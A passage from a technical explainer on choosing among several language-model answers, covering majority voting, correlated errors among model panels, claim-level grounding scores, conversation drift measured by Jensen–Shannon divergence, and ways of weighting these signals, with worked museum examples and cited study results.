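| Questions on which the vote was less likely to be right | 56.6% | 65.7% |
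| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of the vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

If the right answer has a 30% chance per sample and loses the vote, voting lowers expected accuracy on that question by 30 points. If it has a 45% chance and wins, voting raises expected accuracy by 55 points. A smaller number of large gains can therefore outweigh many smaller losses.

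The share of harmed questions makes voting look worse than it is for most users. A question counts as harmed even if voting only lowers the model's chance of answering it correctly from 5% to zero. For users who want as many right answers as possible, the averages are a better measure, and both rose slightly.

Bahuguna also tested whether agreement could be used to decide when to rely on a small vote. The system drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least three-quarters of them agreed. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. With Qwen, this used about a third fewer samples than always drawing 64, and accuracy was almost the same (36.8%). Agreement could not be used to identify the questions on which voting did harm. When at least three-quarters of Llama's samples agreed, their answer was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer than half agreed (30.4%).

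Both models are small and old, and Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models but could not evaluate them within the study's budget, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

### Agreement between free texts

Suppose five candidates answer the museum question like this:

- "The museum is closed on 26 December."
- "It does not open that day."
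- "Sorry, we're shut on Boxing Day."
- "Open from ten until five."
- "Open from ten until five."

A vote on exact wording picks the opening hours with two votes, although three candidates give the other answer in differing words. Wang and colleagues noted that their method could in principle extend to open text, given a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other.

One solution is to group the candidates by meaning and return a member of the largest group. An entailment model compares every pair, and the system groups two texts if each entails the other. This rule can be too strict. It separates "closed from 24 to 26 December" from "closed on 26 December", because only the first entails the second, even though both give the same answer to the visitor's question. Accepting entailment in just one direction could put contradictory answers in the same group. For example,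 "It opens only in the morning" and "It opens only in the afternoon" both entail "It opens that day", so both would be grouped with it. Asking the model whether two texts give the same answer to the question avoids some of these errors.

The other solution is to skip the groups and score each candidate by its average similarity to the others. In GT-MCP, the system with three models and a trust score, Jamshidi and colleagues compute the agreement score of candidate i as:

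AGRᵢ = ½ × Σ κ(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over the two other candidates j

The function κ measures how well two texts agree. It combines entailment, the similarity of the texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes to represent meaning), and a penalty for contradiction. The penalty matters because "The museum is open on 26 December" and "The museum is closed on 26 December" differ by only one word and can have very similar embeddings.

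Suppose candidates 1 and 2 give the museum's normal opening hours in different words, and candidate 3 correctly answers that the museum is closed. Let κ be the same in both directions, with invented values of 0.9 for candidates 1 and 2, 0.2 for candidates 1 and 3, and 0.3 for candidates 2 and 3.

| Candidate | Calculation | Agreement score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (normal hours) | ½ × (0.9 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
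| 2 (normal hours) | ½ × (0.9 + 0.3) | 0.60 |
| 3 (closed) | ½ × (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.25 |

Candidate 2 wins, and candidate 3, the right answer, comes last. With three candidates, the right answer always comes last if the two wrong ones are the most similar pair. Candidate 1's score minus candidate 3's is half the difference between κ(y₁, y₂) and κ(y₂, y₃), which is positive when candidates 1 and 2 are more similar than candidates 2 and 3. The same reasoning shows that candidate 2 also scores higher than candidate 3. In that case, a lone correct candidate can't win on agreement. To win in GT-MCP, it would need a large enough advantage on grounding or drift.

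If κ were always 1 for the same answer and 0 for a different one, the score would be half the number of other candidates that match, and it would rank the candidates as a vote does. Intermediate values favor vague answers. Suppose the candidates are "It opens at ten", "It is closed all day" and "Holiday hours may differ, so please check". If the last has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the others, and those two have a similarity of 0.1 to each other, the vague answer scores 0.5 and the two definite ones score 0.3 each. A vote would be a three-way tie, which at least shows that the candidates disagree.

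### Correlated errors and effective votes

Correlated errors make agreement weaker evidence. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much weaker. Record each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of these values and ρ the average correlation between two voters. The average of N votes then has a variance of σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. For independent votes it would be σ²/N. So N correlated votes vary as much as this number of independent ones:

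effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which sets a limit that no number of extra voters can pass.

| Average correlation ρ | 3 voters | 9 voters | 30 voters | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ for a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel labelled 1,000 items from each of MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, three collections in which 100 people had labelled every item. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. In a fourth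 test, the panel chose the better of two responses for each of 1,000 items from RewardBench. The column on independent voting gives Kohli's estimate of how a panel with the same individual error rates would perform if its members erred independently.

| Test | ρ | Effective votes | Panel's vote | Best single judge | Independent voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
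| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Choosing models from different developers helped little. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and a panel with only the best judge from each developer had 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46. Reasoning first may therefore make one model's samples more varied, as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, without making different models more independent.

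Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and a model that departs from the most common human label on these is not clearly wrong. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. The comparison with the best judge also slightly favors that judge, because identifying it requires the correct labels. The panel is also no longer current. If three newer models had the same correlation as Kohli's panel on MNLI, the agreement score in a system like GT-MCP would be based on about 1.7 effective votes.

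Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how accurate a very large panel could be on true-or-false questions. In their model, each voter has a hidden score for each question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is a difficulty that all voters share, and part is each voter's own random noise. With enough voters the noise averages out, but the panel still fails whenever the shared difficulty makes most of its members fail. If each voter errs with probability ε and the hidden scores have correlation r, the lowest possible error rate is:

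Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 3% at r = 0.2, 10% at r = 0.44 and 17% at r = 0.8. The hidden correlation r differs from ρ, which compares actual errors. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that picking the most accurate models is the best strategy if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate but more varied panel can do better. In an example from a medical exam, a panel of four models with an average accuracy of 72% chose the right answer because three of them got it right. A panel averaging 81% got the same question wrong because almost all its models made the same error.

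The effective-vote formula also applies to repeated samples from one model, but their errors correlate for a different reason. The samples are independent for any given question, but their errors correlate across questions because some questions are harder for the model than others. If a model always answered a given question the same way, ρ would be 1 and voting would change nothing. Fortuna and Bertalanič found ρ between 0.64 and 0.93 in their tests, so 30 samples were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.5 independent votes. They also prove that, for questions with two possible answers, voting over any number of samples can change average accuracy p by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, that is 10 percentage points.

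Neither formula accounts for which wrong answer the voters choose. Suppose nine of 15 voters are wrong on a question. The right answer still wins with six votes if the nine wrong answers are all different, but loses if they are all the same. The same nine voters are wrong in both cases, so the question contributes the same amount to ρ.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that models' errors can be of the second kind. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be inflated by questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. The results for the group were:

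- average of the 15 models: 74.6% correct
- majority vote: 84.3%
- best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro: 90.5%
- oracle: 98.4%

The majority vote beat eleven of the models but lost to the four strongest. Every model had an equal vote, including much weaker ones such as Command R, which scored 57.7%. Lucky guesses inflate the oracle figure, as in other multiple-choice tests. The panel was more recent than Kohli's and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside several older models.

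### When nearly all the samples agree

Many systems treat a large majority as a sign that an answer is safe to return. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding tested this assumption on 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course had collected them, drawing 50 samples for each question they were assigned. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. These are the GPQA results:

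| Model | Vote correct overall | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave matching answers most often, but agreement was a weak sign that its answer was correct. When at least 80% of its samples matched, the answer was right 52% of the time, compared with 48% over all cases. The error rate in these high-agreement cases was therefore 48% (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). This may partly reflect the prompts, because asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason first made its agreement more reliable, and GPT-4.1 was not tested that way. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list. Shuffling the options between samples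 would spread out those votes.

The GPT-4.1 models are old, but in a smaller, exploratory check, Ding found the same overconfidence in recent Claude models, including Opus 4.7. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When Zhang and colleagues reworded each question without changing its meaning, 60% of the models' errors stayed the same in at least 80% of the versions.

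Out of 100 questions, these models would answer about ten wrong, and six of those wrong answers would be consistent. If all 90 right answers were consistent too, about 6% of the consistent answers would be wrong, not 60%. The share would be higher if some right answers were inconsistent. Agreement is thus a much more reliable sign that an answer is right with these models than with GPT-4.1 on GPQA, largely because these models are right more often. A rule that accepts every consistent answer would still accept most of their errors. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

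### The case for voting

Majority voting needs no training data, outside evidence or second model, and it is hard to beat when the wrong answers differ from one another. Komiyama and colleagues compared several selection methods on the 2025 AIME problems, using pools of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B and averaging the results over 16 trials. Two methods used another language model as a judge, and others used reward models, which are trained to score responses.

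| Selector | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | 91.0% |
| Majority vote | 85.4% |
| Language model comparing answers in a tournament | 82.9% |
| Language model choosing from all five at once | 81.3% |
| Best of three reward models | 80.0% |
| Random choice | 76.3% |
| Self-certainty | 75.8% |

The vote recovered about 62% of the gap between a random choice and the oracle. It beat the reward models and self-certainty by more than the margin of error, but its lead over the tournament judge was within that margin. A larger pool can also do less harm to the vote than to a selector that returns the highest-scoring candidate, because one odd response adds only one vote.

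Ding's results support the idea that voting works better when wrong answers can be spread across many options. In all six test conditions, agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers per question, than on GPQA, which has four. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA.

With several models, voting also protects someone who does not know which model is best from picking a weak one. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested five models with an average accuracy of 61.0%, and a vote among them reached 83.2%. The best of the five reached 86.8% alone, so anyone with enough test questions to identify it would have done better using only that model.

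## Checking a candidate against evidence and against the conversation so far

Agreement compares candidates only with each other, so it cannot expose a mistake that most of them share. The other two parts of a trust score use information beyond the set of candidates. Grounding checks a candidate against evidence or accepted claims, and drift measures how far the candidate would move the conversation.

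### From a response to a grounding score

A response usually contains several claims, and the evidence may support only some of them. Most grounding scores therefore test one claim at a time. Jamshidi and colleagues describe the procedure in GT-MCP, their system with three models, in some detail:

1. **Extract the claims.** A program breaks the response into short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. It labels each one as a fact, a hypothesis, a recommendation or a constraint.
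2. **Normalise them.** The program standardises names and word forms and removes duplicates, so that "It's shut on Boxing Day" and "The museum is closed on 26 December" count once.
3. **Find related accepted claims.** For each new claim, the program uses embeddings and shared names to pick the few accepted claims most likely to bear on it.
4. **Test entailment and contradiction.** An accepted claim counts as support if an entailment model finds, with enough probability, that the new claim follows from it. It doesn't count if there is a strong contradiction.
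5. **Average the support** over all the claims in the response.

Instructions and other statements that no evidence could confirm get a low default value. The result is called the causal consistency index (CCI), although the test is mainly one of entailment, not of cause and effect. For a claim v and a response with n claims:

support(v) = (sum of the weights of the accepted claims that support v) / (number of those claims + ε)

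CCI = (sum of support(v) over all claims) / (n + ε)

ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each accepted claim has a weight between 0 and 1. The weight rises if the claim has survived in earlier saved versions of the conversation, if other accepted claims support it, and if at least two well-grounded models agree on it. It falls if the claim conflicts with others that have high weights.

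Suppose a candidate for the museum question reads: "The museum is closed on 26 December. It reopens at ten the next day. The café stays open throughout." With invented weights, the calculation is:

| Claim | Weights of supporting claims | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The museum is closed on 26 December | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The museum reopens at ten on 27 December | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The café stays open throughout | none | 0 |

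The index is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Without the sentence about the café, it would be 0.75.

The formula has some odd effects. More support can lower a claim's score because the weights are averaged: the first claim would score 0.9 without its weaker supporting claim. A claim that the accepted claims contradict scores zero, the same as one they don't cover, because neither has any support. The answer "I don't know whether it opens that day" may contain no claim that the program can test, and would then score zero, the same as an entirely made-up answer.

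The index can also be low for ordinary answers. The answers that GT-MCP selected in its experiments had a mean index of 0.098, and 95% scored below about 0.2. This may be partly because a useful answer usually adds something new, which earlier claims cannot entail. Low weights on the accepted claims would also lower the index.

### Padding, averages and the weakest claim

Averaging can also hide a bad claim among good ones. Suppose a response wrongly states, with no support, that the museum is open on 26 December, then adds four facts copied from the conversation, each with support of 0.9. Its index is 0.72, higher than that of a correct one-line answer with support of 0.7. With 19 copied facts, the index would be 0.855.

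GT-MCP limits this by capping the number of claims per response. With a cap of five, a response with one unsupported claim among those counted can reach only 0.72 in this example. Removing duplicates also helps by preventing a response from repeating one supported fact in different words. But the cap only reduces the benefit of padding, and claims beyond it go unchecked. If the program kept the first five claims, a false sixth claim would not lower the candidate's score.

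Averaging is common outside GT-MCP too. *HalluScan* (2026) checks claims against source documents by comparing each claim with the most similar passage and averaging the entailment probabilities. This adds a weakness, because the most similar passage may not be the one that supports or refutes the claim.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a system called HallDetect, which divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts and compares each claim with all 31 resulting sections. The claim's score is the highest entailment probability in any section minus the highest contradiction probability in any section. HallDetect then takes the geometric mean of the claim scores, which gives the weakest claim more influence than an ordinary mean would. For claims that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is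 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. If any claim scores zero or less, the whole response fails.

This strictness produces many false alarms. On a set of news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on which small model extracted the claims, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. An entailment test on each summary as a whole caught only 52%, but just 17% of its flags were wrong. On summaries of dialogues, almost four in five of HallDetect's flags were wrong. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns as the main weak point, because splitting a text can separate "she" or "it" from the name it refers to and create a false contradiction. Conversations are full of pronouns, so a selector that checks claims against earlier turns is likely to have the same problem.

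False alarms of this kind are a particular problem for a selector, because if the rule fails every candidate, they all get the same score and the selector has no basis for choosing. The averaging rule at least ranks them.

Splitting a response into statements can also lose the claim that matters. Galileo, which sells software for evaluating language models, gives a medical example. Someone asked which risk factors for infection a particular study had found, and a model listed three. The source documents mentioned all three, but not as findings of that study. RAGAS, a rival tool, split the answer into four statements, none of which kept the link between the factors and the study. It found each statement consistent with the documents and gave the answer a perfect score.

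Galileo's own method found the error. It gives a language model the whole response and the documents, asks several times whether the documents support the response, and returns the share of "yes" replies. Galileo chose this example to promote its product, so the example shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Checking a whole response at once may also miss a small error in a long text, as the whole-summary test did.

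### How often the checks are wrong

Recent language models are fairly accurate checkers when they can read the whole source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to decide whether a decision supported a claim, contradicted it or did not address it. Averaged over the models, they marked a claim as supported in:

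- 97.8% of cases where the decision supported it
- 4.3% of cases where the decision contradicted it
- 15.4% of cases where the decision did not address it

Gemini 3 Flash wrongly marked 3.5% of the contradicted and unaddressed claims as supported, while Llama-3.3-70B did so for 19.2%. Llama accepted almost half of the claims that the decision did not address. Gemini 3 Flash helped to build the test, which may have lowered its error rate. As a group, the models had the most trouble with claims that cited a plausible precedent that did not appear in the decision.

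Demir and Canbaz suggest that several checkers could vote, because all seven models were wrong on only eight claims. Judging by their counts, a simple vote might not help much. At least four models were wrong on 158 claims and at least five on 75, so a vote of all seven would have been wrong on between 2.2% and 4.7% of the claims, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

These results are the strongest support here for using grounding to choose between candidates. Demir and Canbaz made the contradicted claims by altering supported ones, for example by reversing the outcome of a case. A selector faces a similar task when only one candidate gives the museum's holiday hours correctly. With the right document, a checker should usually be able to identify the correct candidate even if it is outnumbered.

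Results are worse when the evidence is incomplete. *InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested claims that depend on several pieces of evidence together, and removed some pieces in part of the test. The checker had to accept a claim only if the evidence was complete. The table compares GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with two small entailment models. EntailmentBank contains school science facts, and WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia. Guessing would be right half the time.

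| Test | GPT-4o correct | Entailment models correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EntailmentBank, complete evidence | 97.4% | 77% and 87% |
| EntailmentBank, incomplete evidence | 34.4% | 84% and 79% |
| WiCE, complete evidence | 68.4% | 46% and 55% |
| WiCE, incomplete evidence | 85.3% | 98% and 96% |

GPT-4o accepted about two-thirds of the science claims whose evidence had a gap. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill such gaps from their own knowledge. The entailment models did so much less often, but they rejected about half of the Wikipedia claims that the evidence supported. Adding irrelevant evidence made little difference to most of the results.

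Demir and Canbaz saw the same habit in their hardest cases. One claim described a conviction as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the statute number. Many models marked the claim as supported. They were right about the law, which may be enough for someone who only wants a right answer. But if a checker accepts a claim based on its training rather than the evidence, the grounding score is partly another confidence score, and it will share the errors of any candidate written by the same model or a similar one.

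### Missing support and false claims

A strict support test can reject almost every correct answer if the evidence is brief. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers from three small models to questions with short reference answers. A human annotator, who could consult outside sources, judged 499 answers correct and found a false claim in the other 401. Automatic checkers then judged the same answers. Two of the checkers were recent language models, which received different instructions in separate runs. The counts below combine the results for the three answering models.

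| Checker and instruction | Correct answers rejected (of 499) | False answers accepted (of 401) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment model: does the reference entail the answer? | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4: does the reference support everything? | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4: is anything contradicted or untrue? | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7: does the reference support everything? | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7: is anything contradicted or untrue? | 54 | 58 |

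The entailment model rejected 94% of the correct answers, mostly because they included true details that the reference did not mention. Changing the instruction removed most of GPT-5.4's errors of this kind, but GPT-5.4 then accepted more false answers. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed much less, so using a more capable model does not guarantee that "support" will be interpreted in a particular way.

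This problem would be milder for a selector with full documents, because longer sources confirm more details. Still, the results of Valjakka and colleagues suggest that a grounding score should penalize details the source contradicts more than details it doesn't mention. HallDetect's subtraction does this in principle, but GT-MCP's index gives both kinds zero support. When two candidates give the same correct answer, the index will tend to favor the one with fewer extra details, even if the other's extra details are true and useful.

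### Similar wording as a substitute for support

Another grounding check uses less compute because it skips the claims and the entailment test. It computes one embedding for the answer and another for the evidence, and treats their similarity as support. In *AB-RAG*, Kamthan (2026) tested this in a system that retrieves passages before answering. The similarity was one of three signals meant to show whether an answer was reliable, and Kamthan measured how well each worked alone. The table shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one; guessing would give 50%. The last column is the model's own certainty, measured by token probabilities for Qwen and by agreement among three samples for the other models.

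| Model and questions | Similarity of answer and passages | Model's own certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 51.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 35.3% | 76.9% |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 37.4% | 77.6% |

Similarity was barely better than guessing for the small models and clearly worse for Claude Haiku. Kamthan also compared Claude's HotpotQA answers with the average of the passages, the best-matching passage and the passage ranked first, with results between 31% and 40%.

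Kamthan attributes the failure to length. The answers were often a name or a couple of words, while the passages had around a hundred, and this difference in length and detail dominates the comparison. That explains why the signal carries little information, but not why it favours wrong answers for Claude. The scoring may be responsible, because an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. "Wichita, Kansas" was wrong when the reference was "Wichita". Claude gave many longer answers like this, and they probably resemble the passages more. If so, the signal partly measured wordiness, and more lenient marking would bring the result closer to 50%.

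The test compared answers to different questions, so it measured how well similarity detects errors, not how well it chooses between candidates. There is little reason to expect similarity to do better at choosing, since contradictory answers can have very similar embeddings. Kamthan suggests replacing similarity with an entailment test or a direct search for the answer in the passages, but did not try either. GT-MCP uses embeddings more safely, to find accepted claims that may be relevant, and the entailment model then decides whether those claims support the candidate.

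### Supported but false

Even a perfect entailment test would show only that a claim follows from the evidence. If the evidence were last year's holiday notice, an answer giving last year's hours would pass. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that a good score from their system means that an answer is consistent with the supplied source, not that it is true.

In a conversation, this problem can grow from turn to turn. Suppose GT-MCP accepts at an early turn that "the museum keeps its normal hours over the holidays", with a weight of 0.8. When the visitor later asks about 26 December, a candidate with the normal hours gets support of 0.8, and the correct candidate gets none. If GT-MCP selects the wrong candidate, that candidate's claim can also be accepted and support further claims. The original claim also gains weight for surviving several turns, regardless of whether it is true.

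Shared errors can also enter because agreement between models raises the weight of an accepted claim. If two models make the same mistake and GT-MCP accepts it, their agreement counts as evidence in later turns. Accepted conversation is therefore less independent of the candidates than a document that none of the models wrote. A system can limit the damage by recording the source of each claim, giving documents more weight than its own past answers, and checking again when a source may be out of date.

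### Measuring drift

Unlike grounding, which applies to individual claims, drift applies to the conversation as a whole. To calculate it, a system sorts the accepted content into topics, or into groups of similar claims, and records the share in each group. It then adds the candidate to a copy of the conversation and recalculates the shares. The more the shares change, the higher the drift.

GT-MCP defines the change as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution before the update, Q is the distribution after it, and M = (P + Q) / 2 is their average, then:

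D(P, Q) = ½ × Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / mⱼ) + ½ × Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ / mⱼ)

Groups with a share of zero add nothing to their sum. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and, with natural logarithms, reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) when they have no group in common. The average M keeps the result finite, whereas simpler measures that divide by pⱼ become infinite when a candidate introduces a new topic. Jamshidi and colleagues report a highest drift of 27.63, so their experiments cannot have used this formula as written.

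Suppose the museum conversation has eight accepted claims, four about opening hours and four about tickets. A candidate adds two claims about parking. The shares for hours, tickets and parking go from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The calculation is:

- first sum: 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.45) = 0.105
- second sum: 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.044
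- drift: ½ × (0.105 + 0.044) = 0.075

A candidate that adds two claims about opening hours instead changes the shares to (0.6, 0.4, 0), and its drift is only 0.005.

The system has to calculate drift separately for each candidate if the score is to affect the choice. Suppose the parking candidate has 0.60 from the other signals and the hours candidate has 0.55. Subtracting the same drift from both cannot change their order, but subtracting each candidate's own drift can:

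| Candidate | Before drift | Minus a shared drift of 0.04 | Minus its own drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds parking | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.525 |
| Adds opening hours | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.545 |

Jamshidi and colleagues also define a shared measure, which compares the accepted conversation with a version that includes the new, untrusted material. It can signal that something unusual has arrived, but it can't help choose between candidates because they all share the same value. Even when drift is calculated separately for each candidate, the drift term barely helps to distinguish candidates that cover the same topics, because their scores are almost equal.

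Drift over topics cannot settle the original museum question, because "It is open on 26 December" and "It is closed on 26 December" are both about opening hours and change the topic shares by the same amount. Finer topic groups would separate the two claims, but then any new claim would count as drift, whether true or false.

Drift also depends on the length of the conversation. If the conversation already had 80 accepted claims, split evenly between hours and tickets, the same two claims about parking would have a drift of about 0.009 instead of 0.075. A weight or alarm threshold that suits the start of a conversation may be far too lax later. At any point, a longer candidate can also drift more just because it adds more claims.

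A selector that compares each turn only with the one before could also let a conversation move a long way in small steps without a large penalty. Suppose the share of one topic grows from 50% to 90% and the other shrinks to match. The drift is 0.102 if this happens in a single jump. If it happens in four equal steps, no step exceeds 0.010 and the total is only 0.027. Comparing candidates with an older saved version as well would make gradual movement visible.

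### Corrections and changes of subject

The main objection to a drift penalty is that a good answer sometimes has to depart from the earlier conversation. If the visitor says "I meant the science museum", the best candidate will introduce new content, and a candidate that carries on about the first museum will drift less. The formula has no term for whether a change is right or whether the user asked for it.

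A candidate that corrects an earlier mistake can score worse on both grounding and drift. If the wrong holiday hours are already an accepted claim in the conversation, a candidate with the right hours contradicts that claim, so it gets no grounding for that point. If the system groups claims finely enough, the correct candidate also has more drift than one that repeats the mistake. Both signals then favor the mistake, although they look like separate evidence.

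Drift is only one term in the combined score, so strong new evidence, such as the current holiday notice, can outweigh it if the system adds that evidence to the sources for the grounding score before comparing the candidates. This fails if the system doesn't trust the notice until the conversation supports it, because the system then scores the corrected answer without the evidence that justifies that answer.

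Changes of subject often do little harm to the ranking. If the visitor asks about the science museum and all three candidates answer that question, they all drift by similar amounts, and most of the penalty cancels. The penalty does harm when one candidate ignores the new question and gains an advantage over those that answer it. A designer could reduce this risk by adding the user's latest message to the baseline, so that candidates receive a small penalty for following a request and a large one for introducing an unrequested subject. However, an attacker who can write the user's message could also use it to reduce the penalty for a change of subject.

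Similar penalties do not cancel when the winner's drift is compared with a fixed alarm threshold. If the drift is above that threshold, GT-MCP starts a recovery procedure, which may restore an earlier version of the conversation. To choose how far back to go, it adds the estimated risk in each saved version to a penalty for every step back. It then restores newer material only if accepted claims support it. The penalty limits how much information the system loses, but it depends on the number of steps, not on the value or truth of what they contained. The recovery could therefore remove a necessary correction that had just been selected.

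When drift is high, the system could instead search for a source or ask the user whether the subject has changed. This takes longer, but it avoids treating every large change as an error. An assistant that controls payments may reasonably resist unexpected changes, but the same resistance would be frustrating in one that helps someone explore ideas.

The drift term doesn't help with isolated questions, such as a mathematics problem or a single factual question, because there is no accepted conversation to move away from. P is then either undefined or an arbitrary default. The same is true of the first turn of a conversation, unless the system starts with a task description or a set of trusted facts. A selector should give drift a weight of zero in these cases. Grounding can still help if there is a document to check against, but without one, only agreement can separate the candidates.

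## Combining the signals and setting their weights

Grounding, agreement and drift often favor different candidates. A selector then needs a rule for weighing them, such as how much supporting evidence outweighs two models that disagree. Different rules can select different answers from the same measurements.

### Sums, ranked cases, vetoes and classifiers

In GT-MCP, Jamshidi and colleagues use a weighted sum:

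trust = α × grounding + β × agreement − γ × drift

The weights α, β and γ are all positive, and the candidate with the highest trust wins. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number never changes the winner, so only their ratios affect the choice. But it does change the trust margin (the gap between the best candidate and the next), so readers need to know the weights to interpret a margin of 0.2.

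Because the trust score is a sum, strength on one signal can make up for weakness on another. A candidate with no grounding can win if its agreement is high enough. The formula therefore does not match Jamshidi and colleagues' statement that a candidate needs grounding, agreement and stability together to get high trust.

BSDetector, the early combined score by Chen and Mueller, is a weighted average of two terms:

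confidence = 0.7 × consistency + 0.3 × self-assessment

Consistency is itself a weighted average, with 0.8 on the entailment model's result and 0.2 on exact matches. For self-assessment, the model labels its answer correct (1 point), incorrect (0) or uncertain (0.5), and BSDetector averages two such replies. A perfect self-assessment score can make up for a consistency deficit of at most 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Chen and Mueller kept these weights fixed in all their experiments. They recommend raising the 0.7 weight on consistency for people who trust the model's self-assessment more, but this is backwards because a higher value gives self-assessment less influence.

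TrustScore uses a ranked table of cases. Zheng and colleagues give each combination of an evidence check and a consistency check a fixed score:

| Evidence | Model keeps choosing its answer | Model switches to another option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the answer | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Contradicts the answer | 0.2 | 0 |

The table is equivalent to a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on evidence (scored 1, 0.5 or 0) and 0.2 on consistency (scored 1 or 0). With these weights, a supported answer always beats one that the evidence doesn't support, and consistency only separates answers with the same evidence result. Because there are only six possible scores, a selector based on this table would often produce ties.

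With a veto, the system first rejects every candidate with grounding below a threshold, then chooses among the rest by agreement. A poorly grounded answer therefore cannot win, however popular it is. The threshold needs to be set carefully, because it may reject every candidate if it is too strict or none if it is too lax.

A selector could run a second check only on candidates with borderline scores. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rule to decide which updates a model should learn from during training. It accepts an update that scores above an upper threshold and rejects one that scores below a lower threshold. For scores in between, it runs a second checker and accepts the update only if that checker agrees with enough confidence.

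A trained classifier learns the rule from candidates already marked right or wrong. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, estimates the log-odds that a candidate is right as a constant plus a weighted sum of its signals. GT-MCP uses the same kind of formula to rank candidates, but in logistic regression, training sets the weights and their signs. A decision tree can also learn a veto, or learn to rely on agreement only when no document covers the question. This flexibility requires more labelled examples. The training should compare candidates for the same question, or the classifier may mostly learn which questions are easy.

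### Five candidates under different weights

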